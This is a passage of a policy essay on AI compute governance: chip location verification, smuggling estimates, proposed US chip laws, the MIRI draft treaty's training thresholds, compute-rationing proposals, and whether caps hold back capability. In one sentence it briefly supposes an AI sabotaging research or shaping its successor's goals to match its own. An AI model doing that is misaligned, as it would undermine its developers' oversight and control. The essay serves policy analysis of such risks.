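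In a ping-based system, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. Real signals are slower than light in a vacuum and rarely travel in a straight line, so the chip is usually much closer than that maximum. The method can often place a chip in a region, but is much less suited to identifying the building it is in.

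A quick reply is good evidence that the chip was nearby when it answered, as long as no other machine could have answered for it. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip has moved, because the network may have been busy. A chip that does not reply at all may be in another country, broken or switched off. CSET therefore wants inspectors to follow up suspicious results in person. It expects pings to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but knows of no single method that would be conclusive.

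CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". Pings are cheaper than inspections and scale better. CSET prefers both to the alternatives, which include inventory software, video inspections, and asking owners to mail chips in. It recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS makes any of them compulsory. It also wants a single body to keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and an independent operator to run the servers. But it warns that location verification has significant shortcomings that policymakers have paid too little attention to.

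Chipmakers have not been clear about whether they could track their chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in a proposed law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster's account is the only evidence of what its staff said.

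The version of the proposed Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported AI chips have some way to check for illegal diversion. The department could choose from several methods, including pings and periodic audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could prepare for a "periodic" audit, and proposes that inspectors arrive at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspectors do. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sensible. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait, given how fast AI is moving.

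Congress has not yet passed the act, but it now has a good chance of passing. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and that congressional leaders might release the text within days. The main bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act has been part of the same negotiations. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reports that a further bill, on remote access, has passed the House.

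### How many chips get through

CSET considers it indisputable that sellers and middlemen are diverting AI chips to China and other forbidden destinations, but says nobody knows exactly how many. The largest current estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and his co-authors wrote on 12 November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the models Nvidia designed to stay within US limits. The figure comes from a commercial database that tracks the production and destination of AI chips, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

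Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this figure to "up to 1.5 million" chips, which works out to one kilowatt per chip. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, excluding the rest of the server and cooling, and newer chips draw more, so the real number of chips is probably lower.

Trade statistics provide some independent support. By value, China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records server exports to China. Nanos and his co-authors explain that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them, so servers that travel through a third country appear in only one set of figures. Some of these will be ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, but the average value of those coming through Indonesia and Malaysia is $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many contain AI chips. Nanos and his co-authors estimate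 that the trade visible in public statistics is worth $11 billion or more in 2026.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written for the research group Epoch AI, reports a similar gap for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

These sums account for less than half of the estimated 1.5 gigawatts. Megaspeed paid about $34,000 per chip on average. At that price, the two trade gaps together come to about 420,000 chips, which would draw about 0.6 gigawatts even if each needed 1.5 kilowatts with its server and cooling. The rest of the estimate depends on SemiAnalysis's private data and on routes that these statistics don't cover. SemiAnalysis believes that the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States. I think the true figure could be well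 below 1.5 gigawatts, or above it.

Renting adds a good deal to China's supply. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. He thinks only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips have entered mainland China under licence since the US government began allowing those sales in December 2025. If he is roughly right, export controls have made advanced chips scarcer and more expensive in China but have not come close to keeping them out.

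The leak looks smaller as a share of the world's chips. If all the world's AI chips drew 30 gigawatts, the leaked 1.5 gigawatts would be 5% of the total. The total would have to reach 100 gigawatts for that share to fall to 1.5%, which is the share the AI Futures Project expects the United States and China to miss. The share should fall over time if legal sales grow faster than smuggling, but a hold that capped the production of new chips would stop that decline.

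But smuggled chips could still be declared under a joint agreement. The AI Futures Project's figure assumes China's help, and the Chinese government could probably locate many of the smuggled chips fairly quickly if it wanted to, since they sit in the data centers of well-known companies. The smuggling figures mostly show how chip controls work against a state that doesn't cooperate. They are a reason to doubt that the United States could enforce a worldwide hold alone, but much weaker evidence about how many chips a joint agreement would miss.

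### The companies already inside

Even perfect export controls would not stop AI capabilities from advancing, because the leading American developers already own or lease their chips lawfully. The November rule exempts American companies from the new licences for the five added countries, and the Chip Security Act would apply to chips sent abroad. Neither limits how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind may use data centers in the United States.

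Current policy is designed to keep these companies well supplied. Under the January rule, exporters to China must show that their sales will not take factory capacity away from American customers. IFP presents its proposals on chips and chipmaking equipment as ways to extend the US lead, which it hopes would give the country more time to manage the risks of automated AI research.

A government could use the same tools on its own companies. It could stop all deliveries of new chips, which would slow the growth of compute but leave each developer with an enormous stock for experiments. It could also confiscate chips or make developers switch some of them off. Either measure would substantially restrain capability research, but would also take compute away from alignment research and paying customers.

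A hold therefore needs chip controls to keep chips from developers outside its reach, and a registry with location checks would show a regulator which data centers to watch. A merged national project would need the same controls, so leaks of chips are a weakness of both approaches. The choice between them depends more on whether rules can restrain the developers that already have the chips.

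## Licensing training runs and rationing computing power

A government can restrain developers that already own their chips by capping the size of their training runs or the compute they spend on research of any kind. Training caps are easier to specify, and several laws already use thresholds in FLOP, though mainly to decide who has to file reports. Limits on research compute cover more of the work that raises capability, but somebody has to decide which work that is. To support a hold, a rule must stop capability research at several rival companies at once while allowing alignment research to continue.

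### How many chips a threshold represents

An H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in FP16, a common format that stores each number in 16 bits. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so we can reasonably assume they achieve about 40% of that maximum, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 290.

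A company with a million H100-equivalents could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three days and one of 10²⁴ FLOP in 42 minutes, if the work divided perfectly among the chips. A regulator can therefore learn almost nothing about whether such a company is obeying a training cap by counting its chips, and has to know what the chips are doing.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains some of the strictest training limits anyone has worked out in detail. It sets three thresholds. The last column shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each one, using the conversion above.

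| Threshold | Rule above it | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Report the run, get approval and accept monitoring | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | No further training of a model that has finished pre-training | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training at all | 5 years |

Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. Before a larger run, the government concerned would have to give a new international body the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. The body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considered safe, even above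 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the United States or China objected.

The table uses 16 chips because that is the largest cluster the draft would allow outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the limit. Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and bring it into a declared site. Companies could leave big data centers where they are and still own the chips, but owners of smaller clusters above the limit might have to move them and use them remotely.

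Scher and his co-authors assume that the chips run faster than in the table. In their calculation, the chips use an 8-bit format, which doubles their speed, and achieve 50% of their maximum performance. Sixteen H100s then reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. They conclude that hidden chips could feasibly reach the lowest threshold, but that reaching the highest would be somewhat impractical. They give no time for the middle threshold, which looks like the weak point. On their assumptions, 16 chips would pass 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, at least with a model small enough to fit in the chips' memory. Anyone can already download powerful models, so a small group could break this limit without first training its own.

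A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is well below what developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times that much computation to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap. The draft has precedents for setting a limit below existing levels, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Under the draft, however, companies could keep running the AI models they had trained before the agreement, so the best of those models would set the capability ceiling.

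The same cap would affect rivals differently. A company that had trained a frontier model the month before could keep selling it while the agreement lasted, but the cap would stop a close rival from catching up. Some leading companies might find this attractive, while those just behind would have a strong reason to delay the agreement until their next model was ready. The approval process could also cause trouble, since American and Chinese inspectors could block training runs by each other's companies for commercial reasons as easily as for safety.

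### Restricting research as well as training

The MIRI draft also restricts research, because better methods would otherwise make models more capable under any compute cap. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to train models across many unmonitored sites, better AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. A research division of the international body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to prohibit. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue.

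It is unclear how much alignment research could continue, though the compute limits alone would allow a lot of it. The Claude agents in Anthropic's weak-supervision experiment used only about $18,000 of compute. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, that buys about 10²² FLOP, so the experiment would barely have reached the lowest threshold even if all the compute had gone to training.

The research restrictions could be a bigger obstacle. A better way for a weak supervisor to bring out a strong model's abilities would be useful for alignment but might also help train capable models, so the research division could reasonably classify it as either alignment or capabilities research. The exceptions for safety evaluations would help people who test models, but not necessarily people looking for new training methods. Scher and his co-authors are doubtful about automating alignment research and call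 reliance on it "an irresponsible gamble". Their agreement is meant mainly to buy time and makes no special provision for large numbers of AI researchers working on alignment.

Its rules on running existing models are also out of date. The draft checks chips mainly for forbidden training, because in August 2025 it was not obvious that existing models could speed up AI development much. It warned that models able to automate a substantial part of that work would require controls on inference too, and that these would be more invasive. By May 2026 Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic merged. If governments adopted the draft now, companies could obey every training limit while using their existing models to look for better algorithms. The research restrictions would forbid this, but they rely mostly on interviews, whistleblowers and a few auditors to detect violations.

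### Higher caps and licences

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who wants governments to prevent both AGI and superintelligence, proposes a higher cap in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would start by limiting the total compute behind any model's output to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit and about 50 times the estimate for GPT-4. On the conversion above, reaching that limit would take 290,000 H100s running for 100 days.

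Aguirre would also limit the speed at which a model may run, starting at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about what 250,000 H100s can usefully deliver. This could restrict companies that get better results from an old model by using more computing power to run it, a practice that a training cap doesn't affect, but the proposed limit is high enough to leave them a lot of room.

Aguirre considers compute caps imprecise and thinks they probably will not prevent dangerously powerful AGI unless they are quite low. The plan therefore adds strict legal liability and a system of licences. Developers of the least capable models would only have to notify a regulator, while developers of the most capable would need a licence before starting development. They would also have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe, which independent auditors would check.

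A licence is more flexible than a cap. A regulator could approve a big run for an alignment experiment and refuse a smaller one that seemed reckless. It could also raise the ceiling slowly, as Plan A does before its hold begins. But a flexible rule is harder to apply equally. If the regulator approves one company's run and refuses its rival's, the rival will want an explanation, because the decision gives the first company an advantage worth perhaps billions of dollars.

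Hardware could enforce some licences automatically. Aguirre describes chips that perform a set amount of training or inference and then stop until the regulator grants more. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include similar devices in their plan for a "Compute Pause Button", though they admit that some of the mechanisms, especially those that need hardware changes, are not ready to use.

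Al Ramiah and her co-authors favor compute as the trigger over direct tests of capability, because tests miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, and a regulator can count FLOP before the model exists. As methods improve, the regulator would still use tests to correct the threshold, lowering it when a new model matched an earlier one's score on a broad set of tests with less compute. Scher and his co-authors would prefer to limit capability itself, but say nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

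### What current laws require

Most current laws on frontier AI require developers to provide information. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the computation that 2,900 H100s would perform in 100 days. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The deadline for notification depends on when the developer knows that the run will pass the threshold, so it may fall before training ends, but the developer does not have to wait for permission. The Commission's strongest powers apply to release, where it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the Commission can also update the threshold without the full approval of the European Parliament, which would be useful in a hold.

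California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and publish information about each new frontier model when they release it. They must also assess the risks from using models internally and send summaries of those assessments to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

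Illinois' SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. All three state laws regulate how companies manage and disclose risk, but none limits the size of a training run or requires a developer to get permission before starting one.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the bill's bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could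 face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

The bill would permanently ban superintelligent systems, which Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Plan A would hold AI at about the level of the best human experts, and systems at that level would be illegal under this definition.

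The bill would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, even for internal use. One of these is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say in their own press release that current models can "automate research to build smarter AI". If so, the bill would outlaw models that leading developers already use. Reason is a libertarian magazine and dislikes the whole bill, but this criticism seems right. It matters even to people who want a hold, because the same models can help with both alignment and capability research, and the ban would remove the AI help that many plans for a hold depend on.

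Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which might win some Republican votes. The new bill would need to define that term, which the existing bill uses once without defining.

### Rationing what developers do with their chips

A cap on training runs leaves developers free to spend the rest of their compute on experiments. Compute allocation rules are meant to address this by requiring developers to spend set shares of their compute on specified purposes. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project proposed four options for the United States. Two set compute shares, one limits which models may help with AI research, and one limits risk directly.

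The simplest option is a temporary pause during which companies could use their chips only to serve customers. They could keep selling existing models but could not train new ones, and any spare chips would have to stand idle. Lifland and his co-authors think the government could impose this with very little preparation. They see two main loopholes. Companies could generate training data beforehand and save it for later, and their human engineers could keep making models cheaper to run.

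Such a pause would also stop most alignment research inside the companies. Outside researchers could still pay to use the models, which is enough to test how a model behaves. But many alignment experiments involve training models, and the companies could not run those.

Under the next option, companies would use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research. They could use the remaining 5% for capability research. Larsen and Dean describe a hypothetical developer that uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 4% for safety research, not counting misuse filters. The rule would cut that company's compute for capability research to about a thirteenth and multiply its compute for safety research by six.

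A company might get around the customer minimum if an outside firm paid to generate training data with the company's model, then filtered the data and sold it back. Lifland and his co-authors would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data or other records of external use. Embedded auditors would check that companies complied.

Even if nobody cheated, a percentage rule would slow capability research without stopping it from advancing. If the hypothetical developer doubled its stock of chips every year, its 5% share would be as large as its old capability budget in less than four years. Holding capability at a fixed level would require a fixed limit on the amount of computing power for capability research, or allowing none at all. Another weakness, which Lifland and his co-authors acknowledge, is that fixed shares provide most of their extra time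 while AI is still relatively weak, when slowing down is less valuable than it will be later.

The AI Futures Project's third option would allow companies to use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. The newest models could still serve customers. The rule should delay the point at which an AI can sabotage research or shape its successor's goals to match its own. The public would also see each model before it helped build the next one. Sceptics of rapid self-improvement might accept the rule because, if they are right, it would have little effect.

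This would create only a lag, since the permitted model would improve as new ones got older. Lifland and his co-authors mention a fixed capability limit as an alternative, but think it would be feasible for the United States alone only if the limit were fairly high. Auditors would also have to decide when an AI was helping with AI research. Writing a training program clearly counts, but it is less clear whether fixing the software that schedules work on the company's chips does, though it might speed up research just as much. The rule could make exceptions for safety research, but companies would then have a reason to describe other work as safety research.

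Their preferred long-term system is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations would lead to a catastrophe over a coming period, and the company would have to keep that chance below a limit. A company could reduce its assessed risk without slowing all its work, by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved or by using a safer but less efficient design. It could raise capability whenever it had a strong safety case. The ceiling would therefore be a good way to manage a gradual increase in capability, but it would hold capability in place only if the assessors judged every increase too dangerous. It would also depend on judgments that companies would try hard to influence and that a hostile government could misuse.

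### Publication instead of a definition of safety work

The proposal to devote 25% of compute to safety research leaves open which research counts. Much research improves both safety and capability. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it less likely to do something its user did not want, and also makes it a better product. The company will usually understand a method's likely effects much better than a regulator does, and it has a reason to exaggerate the safety benefits.

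Lifland and his co-authors would have auditors check whether companies had published the research they did with their safety compute. A company that used this compute to find a better training method would fund all the research itself and then have to give the method to its competitors. It would do better to use the compute for work it didn't mind sharing, such as safety research. Outsiders would also notice if a company's published safety work was mostly attempts to make its models smarter.

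Full publication could make the research worse. Safety researchers often need to work with a company's real training code and newest algorithms, and the company may keep these out of the experiments if it has to reveal them. So the proposal would require companies to publish all results but let them withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see everything and would have to make sure that the company published any capability advance. They would still have to judge what counts as one in these cases, but they should have to do so far less often.

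The plan would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that it would do little harm if companies spent all of it on capability. If the published work proved useful for safety, the government would raise the minimum to 25%. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to AI safety nonprofits, which would then choose the projects instead.

I think this proposal is the most promising answer to the problem of telling the two kinds of research apart, but it suits a slowdown better than a hold. Publication removes a company's private reward for capability research, but it doesn't prevent advances, and it shares them with every developer in the world, including those outside the rules. In modelling the proposal, Lifland and his co-authors assume that spending 25% of compute on safety research would raise capability as much as spending another 5% directly on capability research.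 If that is about right, even a company that spent no compute on capability research would continue to advance slowly, and so would everyone who read its papers.

They also describe a version without publication, in which auditors would confirm that the compute was going to safety research, estimate how much the company could gain by using the results in its best models, and adjust the minimum accordingly. This would keep capability advances from spreading but would bring back the difficult judgment that publication was meant to avoid.

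### Pacing only after a trigger

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is more cautious about when governments should intervene. It thinks the risks of automated AI research are serious but poorly understood, and that slowing the frontier could delay new medicines and economic growth. It therefore proposes pacing with an "if-then" condition. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers, developing new applications, making models safer, or helping society withstand attacks and accidents.

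The AI Futures Project would send the compute to much the same places, so the two groups might agree on what a company should do once pacing began. They disagree more about when it should begin and how far it should go. IFP wants to use incentives to shift resources, whereas the AI Futures Project would set legal minimums. IFP also says that frontier AI might still advance much faster under pacing than it does today, so its version of pacing, unlike a hold, is compatible with a long period of rapid progress.

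IFP gives five tests for near-term policies. A policy should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worthwhile even if the risks turn out to be small. It should not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. An immediate rule that all compute must serve customers would probably fail the third test because it would be expensive. A pilot scheme for published safety research could pass all five.

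Waiting for a trigger is difficult because people may disagree about whether it has happened. IFP reports conflicting evidence from 2026. Anthropic's tests suggested that its newest models had moved capability onto a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. Reason reports that in November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mainly because AI was helping with the research. A threshold based on the speed of progress might already have been crossed by one measure but not by another. IFP leaves the thresholds for later analysis.

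### Which rules could support a hold

The rule that all compute must serve customers is the easiest to apply equally. Every company gets the same instruction, auditors have no research to classify, and a government would find it hard to apply the rule unfairly to a company it disliked. The rule could work well for a few weeks or months at the start of a hold, while governments prepared something better. Over several years, it would waste much of the time the hold was meant to provide for alignment research.

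Training caps are also easy to state, and alignment experiments can be useful even when they are quite small. But a cap alone leaves too much capability research untouched. The MIRI draft closes that gap with research bans, which require regulators to decide project by project which work is allowed. Licences and risk ceilings can let regulators make better decisions about individual experiments, but they rely even more on regulators' judgment, which gives rival companies more to argue about.

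For a long hold, the best of these rules is probably a modified version of the one that combines customer service with published safety research. Raising the customer minimum from 70% to 75% would remove the share left for capability research, and the government could keep the safety share at 25%. Because every company would set aside the same percentage, the largest would still have the most safety compute and make the most capability gains from it, but publishing the research would spread many of those gains. The rule would also need to limit how companies use AI for research outside the published share, since a few chips running very capable agents might accomplish a lot.

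So the second premise is only partly true. Rules could cut capability research to a small fraction of its present level without stopping alignment research, but alignment research would probably still raise capability a little. A merged project would have the same problem, but it could keep risky results secret instead of publishing them because it would have no domestic rivals to reassure.

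## Whether limiting computing power limits capability

A cap on training compute restricts one source of capability while others keep improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates how much the others contribute, using a single capability scale that combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held constant, they would still have risen by about 0.3 units a year. A training cap might therefore only halve the pace of progress, though the estimates for constant compute range from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

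### How capability rises under a fixed cap

Algorithmic progress can come from changes to a model's design, training procedure or training data, and data may matter most. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay from September 2026, describes an experiment that compared newer model designs with newer datasets. On a simple reading, better data produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024, though the essay calls that reading naive. Developers can filter text and generate new examples by running existing models, which a training cap does not restrict.

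Developers also train models further after pre-training. Much of this is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from this later training alone. A cap that counted only pre-training compute would not have limited any of those gains. Even a cap on total training compute would not prevent some improvements that need little compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites a 2023 estimate that a single new post-training technique usually improved a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would.

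A developer can also run a finished model for longer on each task. Reasoning models do this by writing out long chains of working before they answer. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute. But long runs are expensive, and each further improvement tends to need several times as much output as the last. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests that if dangerous results took a lot of inference, perhaps only large clusters that inspectors already monitored could produce them.

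Finally, a weaker model can learn from a stronger model's outputs, a method known as distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's capability using 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that distillation helps developers catch up with the best existing model but does not by itself take them beyond it. During a hold, it would mostly help small or hidden projects approach the ceiling, especially if companies still sold access to their best models.

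### How fast a cap erodes

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls a hundredfold in ln 100 ÷ ln *r* years. The best-known older estimate, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), puts *r* at about 3. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²² FLOP in 4.2 years. Those two amounts of compute are the highest and lowest thresholds in the MIRI draft agreement.

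Most newer estimates are higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives 3.5, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 6, and Epoch AI's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 or 60, depending on how one averages the data. The lowest figure, 1.6, comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which studies a public contest to train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s.

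| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, small models | 1.6-fold | 9.8 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 3.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, catching up | 16- to 60-fold | 1.7 to 1.1 years |

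The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figures describe how quickly developers match a capability that somebody has already reached, which they can do partly by distillation. A hidden project trying to match today's models would benefit from that faster rate. Going beyond the best existing model is probably harder, so a licensed company trying to do that would have to rely on the slower rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that even some estimates that agree on a three- or fourfold improvement a year measure different things, and that one of them mostly measures distillation.

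The data are also poor. In MIRI's analysis, the compute needed to reach one capability level fell about twofold a year, while the compute needed to reach another fell 30,000-fold. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* said that such a wide spread showed the method was unreliable. The author agreed that no single figure deserved much confidence, but replied that even the low results were mostly above threefold. The author ended up expecting about twentyfold progress in the coming year, and the commenter agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress.

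A cap lasts longer if governments set it well below the existing frontier. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). New models under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore start with a hundredth of the compute of the largest existing models. The last column of the table shows roughly how long they would take to catch up, after which the cap would no longer hold capability at its old level. At Epoch AI's rate, catching up would take two years, which is about the extra time Amodei wants for alignment research but far short of the ten years in Plan A.

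### Whether better methods need more compute

Those calculations assume that methods would keep improving at the same rate under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. The older estimate implies that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, the researchers removed improvements from a small modern model, separately and together, and measured how much more compute it then needed. All the changes they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total.

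They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. Most did not, except the gain from switching from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a low standard of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to 2023 training runs, the gain from switching to early Transformers was 352-fold. Developers gained another 3.7-fold by better balancing model size and the amount of training data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

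If progress has come mainly from using a few good designs at larger and larger scale, much of it should stop when training runs stop growing. A company that already uses Transformers has little more to gain from them at a fixed size. The training contest fits this explanation, since Gundlach finds gains of only 1.6-fold a year with model size held constant, or about 2.2-fold with better data included.

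This is thin evidence for relying on a cap. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Epoch AI objects that the results must be extrapolated across five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also don't cover better data, reasoning models or anything after 2023. Epoch AI adds that capability rose in the year before its February 2026 article without much growth in training compute. Better data seems a likelier explanation for that rise than designs that work best at large scale.

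*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains depended on scale but questions whether future gains must. In the usual model, capability is *C* = *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute, so doubling either doubles capability. The paper also considers an extreme alternative, *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*. If a cap fixes *T* at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* further has no effect, so under this model a cap would eventually stop progress.

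But researchers may have developed methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Under a cap, they would have strong reason to look for methods that work well at the permitted size, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

Inventing a method can also take very little compute, even if the method is useful only in large training runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used to pre-train two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute went into the experiments that introduced each one. The original Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips, which is 1/250 of the lowest threshold in the MIRI draft. Nine of the innovations took almost no FLOP, though testing some of them required many chips for a short time. Researchers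 limited to eight H100s, or to the compute used to train GPT-2, could still have developed about half of the 36 innovations.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, most later tests at larger scale and whatever companies have kept secret. The innovations therefore took more compute than the figures show, although researchers who were short of compute would probably learn to manage with less. Among innovations that need a significant amount of compute, the amount needed is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, the typical one in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap at that level might then slow the search for new methods as well as their use.

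Gundlach's and Barnett's results are compatible. Under a cap on computing power, researchers could keep inventing methods but could not use the best of them at full scale. Some of these methods would go unnoticed because they look unimpressive in small experiments. The cap might limit capability fairly steadily while everyone obeyed it, but unused ideas would accumulate, and the reward for breaking the cap would grow every year.

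### When AI does the research

A hold that relies on AI for alignment research has another problem, because developers can use the same models to look for better training methods with inference alone. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a cluster of only a few chips can run it. Once such models exist, a government that wants to stop capability research has to control what the models are used for as well as what companies train.

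*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* tries to avoid this by halting development before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research. Plan A sets its ceiling higher because it needs AI to do the alignment work, so it would have to control how people use these models for as long as the hold lasted.

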